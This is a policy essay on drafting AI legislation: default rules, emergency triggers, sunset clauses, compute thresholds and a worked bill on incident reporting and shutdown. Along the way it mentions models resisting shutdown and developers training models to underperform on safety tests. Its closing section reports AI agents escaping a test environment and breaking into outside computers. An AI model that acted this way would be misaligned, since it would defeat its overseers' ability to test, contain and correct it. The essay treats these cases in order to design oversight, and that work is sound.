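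Lipton compares two parts of the Dodd-Frank Act. For mortgages, Congress wrote strict lending standards into the statute, many of which would take effect automatically if the new consumer agency did not issue rules within 18 months of opening. Lenders supplied data, won some changes for small loans and did not sue. For debit card fees, Congress told the Federal Reserve to keep fees "reasonable and proportional" to costs but gave no figure. The Federal Reserve set a cap of 21 cents plus 0.05 percent of each transaction. Lawsuits soon followed, and a federal court in North Dakota struck down the cap in 2025. The case was on appeal when Lipton wrote.

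Two rules are a small sample, and they don't fit the argument perfectly. Merchants brought the debit card lawsuits because they wanted a lower cap, whereas Lipton's argument is mainly about banks that would prefer no cap. The mortgage rules also gave lenders who followed them some protection from lawsuits by borrowers, which was another reason to accept them. But a drafter can follow the advice with very little trouble by making the default apply whenever no valid rule is in force, whether because a court struck the rule down or because the agency never wrote one.

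### A default for missing AI standards

A default for the auditing duty might read (the date is the same invented one as before):

> If no valid testing standards are in force on or after January 1, 2029, auditors must use the latest draft the Secretary has published. If there is no draft, auditors must repeat the safety tests the company ran on the model and publish the results. They may leave out details that would help someone build a weapon or attack a computer system. This default ends when valid standards take effect.

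Auditors could do this without any official standard. Developers would find it expensive and sometimes embarrassing, but they could still release their models. A company that ran hardly any tests would give the auditor little to repeat, so the statute should also list a few tests that every company must run.

A ban on new releases would be closer to the 1984 law and much more frightening. But a leading developer might lose billions of dollars during the ban and would warn Congress that Chinese competitors were catching up. Congress would probably suspend the ban within weeks. Most companies can guess this, so the threat of a ban would do little to make them cooperate.

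### Emergency powers for AI

Chatham House recommends that governments prepare emergency powers that start automatically under specific conditions set in advance. Officials could then quickly demand data from companies, temporarily restrict AI operations and contact other governments through agreed channels. The recommendation doesn't specify what the conditions should be or who should confirm that they have been met, which are the hardest parts to draft.

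An event can give an official a power or place a duty directly on a company. A duty works faster because nobody has to decide to use it. A power gives the official a chance to notice, for example, that shutting down a model would also shut down a hospital's booking system. Some harms could spread within minutes, which is too fast for either approach, so Chatham House also wants developers to build in circuit breakers that stop a system from producing certain dangerous outputs and kill switches that pause the whole system. Senator Kennedy's off-switch bill would have left control of the switch with the companies.

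The drafter also has to choose whether the trigger is a harm or a capability. Investigators can often confirm a harm, such as "the model has broken into another organisation's computers", but only after the damage has begun. A trigger based on a capability, such as "the model can help a beginner to make a biological weapon", could prevent the harm, but officials would depend on tests that the developer usually runs itself.

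*China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (The Strategist, February 2026) called China the only country with a national plan for an AI crisis. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes China's preparations. The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidelines that a national standards committee issued that September divide incidents involving generative AI into ten categories and four levels of severity. They also divide the work into four phases: preparing for an emergency, watching for early signs, responding, and repairing the damage.

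Severity levels let officials respond to a minor incident without using their most drastic powers. Western rules already set reporting deadlines by severity. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models gives a developer two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, while California allows 24 hours when someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Mistakes about severity matter less under these rules because they require only a report.

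China's system is less complete than the list of phases suggests. Zhang and colleagues find that its AI rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems, and that measures to prevent catastrophe remain underdeveloped. The capability triggers come from a separate, voluntary framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published in July 2025. When a model approaches a "yellow line", its developer should add protection and oversight. Crossing a "red line" can lead to limits on further development or release.

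One of those red lines is lowering the barriers to acquiring and spreading harmful biological agents. This would be too vague as a legal trigger, since a good textbook lowers the barriers a little. The framework proposes standard biology tests to measure the danger, so a law could name a test and a score. But developers would then have a reason to train their models to do badly on that test, and officials would have to replace it regularly.

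### False alarms and missed emergencies

In 2009 several European governments had contracts that committed them to buy influenza vaccine once the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic. WHO's criteria were based on how widely a virus had spread and set no minimum for how many people it killed. WHO declared a pandemic of H1N1 influenza that June, which activated the contracts. The virus was milder than many experts had feared, and governments were left with millions of unused doses. Critics accused WHO of exaggerating.

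The World Bank made the opposite mistake with a pandemic insurance scheme it launched in 2017. Investors had wanted a precise trigger, and for Ebola the insurance paid out only if the virus had killed at least 20 people in a second country. An outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo then killed more than 2,000 people from 2018 to 2020 without meeting that condition.

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, notes that false alarms damage a system's credibility and create pressure to relax it, while missed alarms let harm build up unnoticed. Serious emergencies are rare, so even a fairly accurate system can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose officials receive 1,000 reports of dangerous AI behaviour in a year, and five are real emergencies. A check that catches all five but wrongly flags 2 percent of the others will also flag about 20 harmless cases.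 If every flag triggered a shutdown, about four out of five shutdowns would be mistakes.

The first consequence should therefore be easy to reverse and should burden the developer fairly little even if the alarm proves false, such as keeping records and pausing the copies of the model that were involved. Shutting down the whole model should require a second check.

Mengesha suggests finding some of the problems beforehand. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each tell a public authority what they would do in a given scenario and at what threshold. An independent panel with rotating members would choose the scenarios. The filings could reveal, for instance, that a cloud provider intends to wait for a government order while the government expects the provider to act first. Companies might also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed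 to act when their own threshold was met. But a company could set its threshold very high, so the statute would still need a minimum requirement.

### Disputed causes and pressured officials

When an AI agent attacks a computer network, the victim may at first see only an ordinary break-in. Other AI emergencies may not involve a break-in. The Strategist points out that Australia defines a cyber incident by its effect on the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data. A chatbot that coaches someone through making a biological weapon affects none of these, so officials could waste time working out which plan applies and who is in charge.

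Chatham House proposes that allied governments investigate and attribute incidents jointly, but accepts that few attributions will convince everyone. A drafter can make the response depend less on attribution. A short pause could require only good evidence that a company's system was involved, whatever the cause. Fines and longer restrictions could wait until investigators know whether the cause was a faulty model, a careless employee or a criminal who stole an account.

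Whoever certifies the event will also come under pressure. During the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, WHO did not declare an international emergency until August 8, 2014, more than four months after officials had confirmed the outbreak. Internal emails later showed that WHO staff had worried about angering the affected countries and harming their economies. An official deciding whether to suspend a leading AI model would have similar worries and would also get calls from the company and its customers.

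An independent panel might resist the pressure better, but American law limits how independent it can be. In 1986 the Supreme Court struck down part of an earlier automatic budget-cutting law because Congress had given the decisive calculation to an official whom only Congress could remove. More recent rulings have made it harder to protect executive officials from dismissal by the president. It helps to leave the panel as little to judge as possible, as in this clause (the numbers are invented):

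> If an AI system breaks into another organisation's computers, the company running it must pause every copy that took part within six hours of learning of the break-in, and keep all records. A panel of three engineers must decide within 72 hours whether the break-in happened, and publish its reasons. If at least two find that it did, the pause continues until the company fixes the fault or 30 days pass, whichever comes first. Otherwise the pause ends.

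The company has to act first, so the pause doesn't depend on a nervous official to order it. The panel has to answer one factual question, and if it doesn't answer in time, the pause ends. This protects the company from officials who would rather leave a shutdown in place than take responsibility for lifting it. Continuing the pause by default would be safer for the public, and a drafter might reasonably choose that for models that could cause mass deaths.

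A company could still avoid the duty by not looking for break-ins, since the six hours start only when it learns of one. The clause therefore needs a monitoring duty to go with it, and the six hours should also start when the victim or the government notifies the company.

### Keeping emergency powers within limits

A government with the power to shut down AI systems could use that power against a company that criticised it, or keep it long after an emergency ends. Chatham House wants public scrutiny, limits that judges enforce and strict transparency.

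The National Emergencies Act of 1976 shows how such limits can fail. It lets the president declare an emergency and renew it every year, and the one President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 is still in force. The Act originally let Congress end an emergency by a vote of both chambers, but a 1983 Supreme Court decision made such votes ineffective without the president's signature. In 2019 both chambers voted to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border. He vetoed the resolution, and the House fell short of the two-thirds needed to override the veto.

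An AI emergency power should therefore end after a few weeks unless the legislature votes to continue it (the next section covers sunset clauses in general). The statute should also list the permitted actions. The Strategist's suggestions include restricting access to a model, rolling back an AI-enabled service and isolating the affected systems. None of these requires officials to take over a company or read its customers' messages, and the statute can expressly forbid both. A company should be able to go to court within days, because a small developer might not survive a month-long pause that a judge later finds unlawful.

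### Treaties that wait for an event

A conditional treaty applies the same idea between governments. They ratify it in calm conditions, but its main duties begin only after a specified event. This should make it easier to join, since governments give up nothing today by agreeing to a pause on AI training that may never happen. Chatham House's red lines are a lighter version that doesn't require a comprehensive treaty. Crossing an agreed line activates a protocol such as threat reporting.

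The line at which a duty begins should be as exact as possible. Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which players had to jointly contribute enough money to avoid a disaster. Cooperation collapsed when they did not know exactly how much was enough, even among players who wanted it to succeed. Governments that are unsure when a duty begins may similarly wait to see what the others do.

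The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a well-designed trigger for restoring sanctions. After the United Nations Security Council lifted its sanctions, any country in the agreement could report a serious violation by Iran. The sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. This prevented Russia or China from using a veto to protect Iran, which they could have done if restoring the sanctions had required a vote.

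Governments still argued about who could use the trigger. The United States tried to use it in August 2020, two years after leaving the agreement, and 13 of the Council's 15 members objected that it no longer had the right. Britain, France and Germany succeeded in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month, but Russia and China refused to recognise them. The trigger changed the legal position automatically, but it couldn't make governments that disagreed enforce the sanctions.

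An AI treaty could reverse the vote in the same way. A pause on the largest training runs might begin 14 days after a country reported a specified event, unless most of the parties, including the United States and China, voted to cancel it. The pause would also bind the country that made the report, which should discourage false alarms. A country that was behind in AI might still want a pause, so the treaty should require a second country to support the report and let the pause lapse after perhaps 60 days.

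## Keeping a hurried rule from becoming permanent

An emergency power to shut down an AI model can end after a few weeks, because nobody expects a shutdown to last. It is harder to decide how long the ordinary duties in a core should stay in force. Legislators want a reporting duty to outlast the crisis, but they may have chosen its figures in a hurry. A drafter can give the rule an expiry date, require regular reviews or let an agency revise the figures.

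### How a rule settles in

A rule can survive for decades even if no one thinks it is good. Companies that have paid to comply would lose their advantage if the rule were repealed, like the tanker owners who had already bought double hulls. Agencies and contractors also come to depend on it. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, Congress's 2002 response to the Enron scandal, created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to supervise auditors. *SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014) reported that the board had more than 600 staff and a budget of $180 million. The money comes from fees on companies and audit firms, so Congress can't cut the board's funding through the normal budget process. The firms that audit AI companies under the White House Accord could become a similar constituency within a few years.

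Repealing a law takes as many votes as passing it, and the fear that produced those votes has usually gone by the time repeal is considered. A legislator gains little from correcting an obscure threshold and risks blame if a disaster follows.

*Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law*, by the Yale law professor Roberta Romano, gives examples of American financial laws that were slow to change. Congress took eleven years to make fairly small changes to its 1977 law on foreign bribery. The Banking Act of 1933, known as Glass-Steagall, separated ordinary banks from investment banks, and Congress repealed the separation only in 1999. The Act was just 37 pages long, so a short law can be as hard to change as a long one. Romano says there was substantial agreement about its flaws long before the repeal. Some people, however, blame the repeal for the 2008 crisis and would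 say the rule ended too soon.

### The PATRIOT Act's expiry dates

President Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act on October 26, 2001, 45 days after the September 11 attacks. It had more than 150 sections, many of which widened the government's surveillance powers. Congress set 16 of the sections to expire on December 31, 2005, and in 2004 it added another power with the same expiry date.

| Power | What it allowed | What happened |
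|---|---|---|
| 14 sections | Among other things, wiretaps in terrorism and hacking cases, and sharing intelligence with the police | Permanent since March 2006 |
| Roving wiretaps (section 206) | Surveillance that follows a person who changes phones | Lapsed March 15, 2020 |
| Business records (section 215) | Court orders for "any tangible thing" relevant to an investigation | Lapsed March 15, 2020 |
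| "Lone wolf" power (2004) | Surveillance of a foreign terrorism suspect with no known link to a group or government | Lapsed March 15, 2020 |

The first review was serious. The Congressional Research Service's *USA PATRIOT Improvement and Reauthorization Act of 2005* recounts that in December 2005 the Senate refused to end debate on a renewal bill because some members wanted stronger protection for civil liberties. Congress postponed the expiry twice, by about ten weeks in all, while members negotiated. The critics won several safeguards. A senior FBI official had to approve any request for library, medical or tax records. The recipient of an order could challenge it in court, and the Justice Department's inspector general had to audit how the FBI used the power.

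In return, 14 of the 16 sections became permanent. The American Civil Liberties Union complained in its *Summary of Conference Report on Patriot Act Reauthorization* that only three of the scores of new surveillance powers still had expiry dates.

Congress extended those three powers nine times between 2005 and 2019, according to the dates in *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (Liu, 2021). Five of the extensions lasted three months or less, which avoided a lapse but left little time for a review. After the Justice Department admitted in September 2009 that it had never used the lone wolf power, Congress renewed that power six more times.

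Section 215 shows a worse failure. From May 2006 the secret court that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance let the government use the provision to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. The public learned of this only in 2013, when the contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents about it. Congress had renewed the power for four years in 2011, and many members who voted for it probably didn't know about the bulk collection. Reviewers can't correct a practice they don't know about, so an AI law that lets officials demand information from developers or suspend a model should require published figures on how often they use these powers.

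After the leaks, the expiry date became very useful to the programme's critics, because supporters could no longer keep it unchanged just by blocking a bill. The three powers lapsed on June 1, 2015, and a day later Congress restored them with new limits in the USA FREEDOM Act. This is probably the best evidence for sunset clauses.

The final lapse was closer to an accident. The powers expired on March 15, 2020, as the pandemic reached the United States. The Senate passed a 77-day extension, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The FBI's FISA Process Is Broken, But It Won't Be Fixed* (2020), but the House did not. The law firm Wiley noted in *Government FISA Authorities Sunset With No Clear Path For Reauthorization* (2020) that the expiry got little attention amid the coronavirus bills, although the government had called these powers critical for years. The Congressional Research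 Service (2024) still listed them as expired. Investigators can still use them for investigations that began, or offences that took place, before the expiry date, so the effect of the lapse has been gradual.

### Romano's case for expiry by default

Romano thinks financial laws passed in a crisis should expire after five or six years unless Congress votes to keep them. She argues that legislators in a crisis have to be seen to act before anyone understands what went wrong, so they turn to proposals that advocates wrote earlier, often for other problems. Once the law has passed, its mistakes are hard to fix because a bill to change it can be blocked at many points. With an expiry date, Congress has to decide again once people know more about the causes of the crisis and the effects of the law.

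*Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, the postscript to her article, objects to laws that combine off-the-rack solutions with open-ended delegation to agencies, which fairly describes a careless layered proposal.

She thinks an expiry date alone is not enough, because busy legislators might renew the law without examining it. She would also have the statute say how the law should be judged, such as by whether it made banks safer and whether it raised the cost of credit for small businesses. A paid panel of independent experts would recommend keeping, changing or repealing the law. If the committees in Congress did not act on the recommendation, it would automatically go to a vote in each chamber.

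Romano's evidence comes mostly from the American states. In the late 1970s, 35 legislatures passed laws that made agencies expire unless they were renewed after a review. The reviews closed some minor agencies but no major ones, and they improved how others worked. Enthusiasm had faded by 1990 because the reviews took so much time and money, though more than 20 states still have some version of these laws. Romano accepts that the research is limited and mostly qualitative.

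The Columbia law professor John Coffee raised two objections to sunset clauses. He expects that by the time of the review the public will have lost interest and the financial industry will control the result. He also thinks overbroad rules get trimmed quickly even without a sunset, so the greater danger is that reform is too weak.

Romano replies that unions, pension funds and trial lawyers lobby all year round, that businesses often disagree with each other, and that congressional hearings are much more visible than agency rulemaking. She also finds Coffee inconsistent because he treats agencies as too close to industry yet trusts them to correct bad rules. That charge seems weak, because an agency too close to industry will readily remove a rule's mistakes, though it may remove the useful parts as well.

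For AI, much depends on who would take part in the review. Financial reform has large organised supporters, as Romano says, but AI safety groups are small compared with the companies they want to regulate. Coffee's first objection is therefore probably stronger for AI than for banking.

### What happened to Sarbanes-Oxley

Romano and her critics both use the Sarbanes-Oxley Act as evidence. They mainly disagree about the required audits of internal financial controls.

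Coates and Srinivasan reviewed more than 120 studies and found that the Act had survived almost intact. They could not tell whether its benefits exceeded its costs, because most of its effects, other than the direct costs, are hard to count. So nobody can show whether the country would have been better off if the Act had expired in 2007 or 2008.

They reply to critics like Romano that Congress had built in a way to correct the rule. The PCAOB wrote the auditing standard, so it could also relax it. The first version, in 2004, led to long and expensive checks. In 2007 the board replaced it with one that let auditors concentrate on the biggest risks, and most respondents to a later SEC survey reported savings of 25 percent or more a year. Romano answers that the agencies acted largely because Congress was threatening to. Both accounts can be true, and a drafter can use both, because having an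 agency revise the rules probably works better when legislators are watching.

Coates (2025), in *Testimony of John C. Coates IV*, updated the argument for a House subcommittee. He noted that audit fees were nearly flat from 2012 to 2021 after inflation. He also pointed out that 2021 was a record year for new stock market listings, so the Act can't have stopped companies from going public. That argument is weak, because more than half of that year's listings were shell companies raising money to buy a business. Coates has also been the SEC's general counsel and an adviser to the PCAOB, so he is not a neutral observer. Still, the trade publication Compliance Week gave a similar account, reporting that ten years after the Act many companies had absorbed the changes and moved on.

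The requirement has changed a great deal for smaller companies, as the history in the SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) shows:

| Year | Who decided | Companies excused from the auditor's check |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 to 2009 | SEC | Those with under $75 million of shares in outside investors' hands, by repeated delays |
| 2010 | Congress | The same companies, permanently |
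| 2012 | Congress | Most newly listed companies, for up to five years |
| 2020 | SEC | Many more companies with revenue under $100 million |
| 2026 (proposed) | SEC | All those with under $2 billion of shares in outside investors' hands, and any company in its first five years of public reporting |

The latest plan, still a proposal at the end of October 2026, would newly exempt 26.7 percent of reporting companies, according to Gibson Dunn's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations*. Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, told the SEC that the plan would turn what Congress meant as a temporary on-ramp into the permanent default for about 81 percent of companies.

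Every change in the table loosened the requirement, and none needed a sunset clause. This counts against Romano's description of financial regulation as a ratchet that only tightens. Congress made two of the changes by ordinary amendment, which also counts against the claim that layering is what prevents lock-in.

When Congress exempted the smallest companies in 2010, it exempted every company outside two categories that the SEC defines, instead of writing $75 million into the statute. The SEC could therefore enlarge the exemption later by redefining the categories. An AI law that exempts "small developers, as the Secretary defines them" would let the Secretary do the same. The statute should cap the exemption, for example by excluding any company that has spent more than $1 billion on training.

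The same SEC document shows how a fixed number can go out of date. In 2005 the SEC reserved its strictest deadlines for companies with at least $700 million of shares held by outside investors. About 18 percent of companies on the main markets qualified. The threshold stayed the same while share prices rose, and the group has grown to about 35 percent of reporting companies. In 2012, by contrast, Congress set a $1 billion revenue limit for the relief it gave newly listed companies and told the SEC to adjust the limit for inflation every five years. The limit is now $1.235 billion.

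### Compute thresholds in three texts

Compute thresholds are AI law's equivalent of the $700 million line. Three prominent texts use one to determine which models need extra attention, and each has a different procedure for changing it.

| | US executive order, 2023 | EU AI Act, 2024 | California's SB 53, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ operations |
| Effect of passing it | The developer reports its training plans and safety tests to the government | The law presumes a "systemic risk" and adds safety duties | The developer publishes safety information and reports serious incidents |
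| Who can change it | The Secretary of Commerce | The European Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | The legislature, after a yearly recommendation from a state department |
| Changed by December 2026? | No, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 | Apparently not | Apparently not |

The American order was layered much as this kind of proposal should be. According to the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), the threshold applied only until the Secretary of Commerce set other technical conditions, which the Secretary then had to update regularly. The order set a separate threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousand times lower than the general threshold of 10²⁶. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule that kept the 10²⁶ figure, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump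 took office and revoked the order, which AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) lists as defunct.

The order lasted less than fifteen months. A president can sign such an order alone, and the next one can cancel it just as easily. But California adopted the order's figure in 2025, and so did South Korea's ministry in its decree. Although both had reasons to match other countries' rules, a figure that American officials chose as a stopgap in 2023 now determines legal duties in both places. Any drafter who writes a provisional number should expect others to copy it.

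Under Article 51 of the AI Act, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, the Commission "shall" amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, so it has a duty to revise as well as the power. Parliament or the Council then has three months to object, and can extend that by another three. The Commission's power lasts five years and renews automatically unless either body opposes the renewal. The Act sets no deadline for the Commission to decide whether a change is necessary.

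In February 2026 an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). Two months later, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that the Commission had not committed to one. Tens of models were about to pass the threshold. Caution is reasonable because companies want to know a year ahead whether the rules will cover their next model, but a duty to act "when necessary" is easy to put off.

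California requires its Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. The first recommendation is due by January 1, 2027. The department can't change the definitions itself, and the legislature doesn't have to vote on its recommendations.

### How fast a fixed threshold ages

If the computation needed to train an equally capable model falls by a factor *r* each year, then a model that needed *C* operations when the law passed will need only

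*C* / *r*ᵗ

operations *t* years later. The threefold yearly fall that Scher and colleagues cite means that *r* is 3. On that estimate, a 10²⁶ threshold misses after two years a model that was trained with 10²⁶ / 9, or about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, although it is as capable as the models the law was written to cover.

| Years after the law passes | Computation that matches a 10²⁶ model | Computation that matches a 10²⁵ model |
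|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²³ | 4.1 × 10²² |

EU negotiators settled on a training compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2023. Three years later, it would have to be about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP to cover equally capable models.

The rate is quite uncertain. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, which means *r* is about 2.8. Their range ran from five to fourteen months. After two years, the computation needed to match a 10²⁶ model could therefore be anywhere from 3.6 × 10²⁴ to 3.0 × 10²⁵. Their data covered models released up to 2023, before developers relied heavily on newer methods such as training a small model on the answers of a larger one.

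The price of getting an AI model to do a given task has also been falling, often faster, but partly because chips get cheaper, companies accept lower profits and engineers find more efficient ways to run a finished model. A drafter who lowered a compute threshold at that rate would lower it much too quickly.

A fixed threshold can also become too low. Developers use more computation each year, so models that are no longer among the most advanced start to pass it, as the EU is finding. The same threshold can therefore be too high to catch a capable small model and too low to single out the leading developers. Article 51 mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to change the threshold. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, but more efficient hardware makes computation cheaper, so more models pass the threshold, which is a reason to raise it. The phrase "state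 of the art" suggests that the EU mainly wants the threshold to keep pace with the leading developers, but this isn't explicit in the Act.

The drafter should write the threshold's purpose next to the number, because the purpose determines which way the threshold should move. A threshold meant to find models that could help someone make a weapon should generally fall, while one meant to spare everyone except the leading companies should rise.

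Congress could also index the threshold, as it did with the revenue limit of 2012, but a fixed yearly cut would soon make it too low. After five years at *r* = 3, the threshold would be 4.1 × 10²³ operations. At the H100 speed assumed earlier, a training run of that size takes about 114,000 chip-hours, which would cost perhaps a few hundred thousand dollars to rent. Many companies and some university groups could afford that. By then society may also have adapted to what those models can do, for example by fixing the software flaws they can find.

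### Choosing between the three devices

| Device | Record | Main cost | Danger that a good rule ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | PATRIOT Act: 14 of 16 sections permanent at the first renewal, the other powers reformed in 2015 and lapsed in 2020 | A new vote each time, and uncertainty for everyone | High, because a minority can block renewal |
| Compulsory review | California: first recommendation due January 2027. US lead limit: reviews due every five years, no change for thirty | Staff and expert time | Low |
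| Delegated revision | Auditing standard: relaxed after three years. EU compute threshold: apparently no change in over two years | Little for legislators, more for the agency | Low for the whole rule, but the agency can weaken it |

A sunset clause can end a good rule, the danger in the last column, because the obstacles that make bad rules hard to repeal also make good ones hard to renew. From 2007 the federal government required chemical plants that terrorists might attack to meet security standards, under a law with an expiry date. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend the law, and the main chemical industry group supported the extension. Senator Rand Paul, who later stopped the off-switch bill, objected to passing it by unanimous consent. The law lapsed that month for about 3,200 high-risk sites, and Congress still had not restored it two years later.

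The PATRIOT Act's sunset clauses are also a misleading guide for duties on companies. Officials who hold a surveillance power will argue for its renewal, so a sunset clause gives critics something to bargain with. Companies under a duty with a sunset clause need only wait for it to expire. An AI law should therefore put sunset clauses on government powers, such as the power to suspend a model, but usually not on company duties, such as reporting incidents.

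Compulsory reviews seldom eliminate a good rule, but officials often finish them late. The Clean Air Act requires EPA to review its air quality limits every five years. EPA set a limit for lead in 1978 and did not change it until 2008, when it made the limit ten times stricter after a court ordered it to complete a review. Missing a review deadline should have a consequence, as should missing a rulemaking deadline.

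Romano discusses a compromise that Stephen Breyer proposed before he became a Supreme Court justice, in which experts review a programme and Congress has to vote on their recommendation, but the programme continues if Congress rejects the recommendation. This prevents an accidental lapse but gives up the leverage that critics of surveillance had in 2015. That leverage matters less for a duty that companies already want to weaken. Romano would instead keep the expiry date and limit debate on the renewal, so that a minority of senators could not block it.

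The devices can be combined, as in this example (the figures and dates are invented):

> The Secretary must review the compute threshold every year, so that it keeps covering models as capable as those it covered when this Act passed. The Secretary must then change the threshold by rule or publish reasons for keeping it. If the Secretary does neither by the end of a year, the threshold falls by half, but never below 10²⁵ operations. The power to suspend an AI model ends on May 1, 2029 unless Congress renews it. The duty to report incidents does not expire, but each chamber must vote by May 1, 2030 on whether to amend it.

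Halving the threshold is a smaller change than a threefold fall, so the automatic change is more likely to be too small than too large. Developers just below the threshold would have a reason to press the Secretary to finish the review. A Secretary who opposes the law could still publish poor reasons every year, so the statute should let a court reject reasons that ignore the evidence.

Several of the PATRIOT Act's deadlines fell in the last days of December, when Congress is rushing to finish other business, and legislators passed short extensions. A date in the spring of a year without a federal election gives legislators more time. Romano's five or six years would be too long for most AI rules, since a fixed threshold could be off by a factor of more than 200 by then. Two or three years is more sensible for a power that officials will use often. A power meant for rare emergencies may need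 longer, because otherwise Congress might have to decide whether to renew it before anyone has used it.

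## A worked draft tested against three crises and hurried amendment

Devices that work separately can fail in combination, so a drafter should try to break the whole proposal before a legislature does. The example here is a hypothetical national law, with invented figures, that requires developers of the most capable AI models to report serious incidents and keep a tested means of shutting those models down.

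### The draft

The core is about 130 words long:

> This Act applies to a company that has spent more than $100 million on computing power to train an AI model. The company must report to the Secretary of Commerce any incident in which the model, in use or in testing, causes a death, breaks into another organisation's computers or resists shutdown. It must report within 72 hours of learning of the incident. The company must be able to shut down every copy of the model that it runs within one hour. It must test this twice a year and send the Secretary the results. The Secretary may fine the company up to $1 million for each day it breaks either duty. The reporting duty begins 30 days after this Act passes and the shutdown duty after 180 days.

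Five more clauses bring the bill to about 300 words. The dates assume that Congress passes it in early 2027.

| Part | Clause |
|---|---|
| Delegated details | The Secretary may by rule lower the spending figures to no less than $1 million, add incidents to the list, and set standards for reports and shutdown tests. |
| Stage | From January 1, 2028, a company that has spent more than $10 million on computing power to train a model must also report incidents. |
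| Deadline default | If no valid standard for shutdown tests is in force a year or more after this Act passes, each test must stop every copy the company runs for ten minutes while an independent engineer watches. |
| Event trigger | If the model breaks into another organisation's computers, the company must pause every copy it runs that took part, within six hours of learning of the break-in. The Secretary may then order it, once per incident, to shut down the whole model for up to 14 days. |
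| Review | The power to order a shutdown ends on May 1, 2029 unless Congress renews it. By that date each chamber must vote on whether to amend the rest of this Act. |

Under the earlier test for what belongs in a statute, the incidents and the starting figures stay in the Act, and the Secretary decides how engineers test an off switch. The default of two ten-minute stops a year is crude but bearable. A company that earns $30 billion a year from a model would lose about $1.1 million in sales, though its customers might lose more.

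### Two House bills with similar duties

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, sponsored the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) and co-sponsored Ted Lieu's shutdown bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026).

| | Worked draft | Incident Reporting Act | Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | About 300 words | 16 widely spaced pages | 15 widely spaced pages |
| Who must comply | Companies that spent over $100 million on computing power for a model | Developers that the Commerce Department designates | Companies that offer a model with computing costs over $100 million and earn at least $500 million a year from it |
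| When the duties start | 30 and 180 days after passage | After Commerce designates the models, due within 180 days | After CISA issues a rule, due within 90 days |
| Time to report | 72 hours | At most 7 days | 15 days |
| Incidents during testing | Included | Partly excluded | Excluded |
| Highest daily fine | $1 million | $2 million | $2 million, or $20 million for defying a shutdown order |
| Expiry date | For the shutdown power only | None | None |

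The Kill Switch Act leaves the requirement for an off switch to a rule, which the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, must issue within 90 days. CISA has already spent more than four years on its rule for cyber incident reports. In the press release *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), Lieu's office wrote that the bill would ensure that developers can throttle, suspend or shut down their systems. But under the bill, the Secretary only has to consider requiring throttling.

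The bill would also let the Secretary order a shutdown of any length after a serious incident. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but if the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The worked draft's 14-day limit is safer for companies, but the draft should add a quick appeal.

Lieu's bill handles small problems better than the worked draft, because companies would have to be able to cut off a single account or pattern of use, while the draft requires only the ability to stop every copy. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everybody, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A narrow order under the worked draft could have the same result,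 so the Secretary's standard should also require the ability to do partial shutdowns.

### Agents that leave a test environment

Suppose several AI agents leave a developer's test environment and spend two days inside a hospital group's computers. Under the worked draft, the developer must pause them within six hours of learning of the break-in and report it within 72. The Secretary can order a wider shutdown.

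These duties apply because the core covers models "in testing". The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 happened during an internal OpenAI evaluation that prompted models to attempt complex attacks. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California decided the break-in did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, the state's AI safety law. In most cases, SB 53 counts a loss of control only if somebody dies or is injured.

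Lieu introduced the Kill Switch Act days after the break-in became public, but the bill might not have covered it either. The bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI could have argued that the break-in was part of a test, and the government could have answered that the test ended when the agents got out.

The Incident Reporting Act has a narrower exclusion. A developer would still have to report behaviour provoked by a test if it suggested the model would act similarly in normal use. The bill also covers near misses that only luck kept from becoming serious. A drafter could borrow this wording if companies complain about having to report every strange test result.

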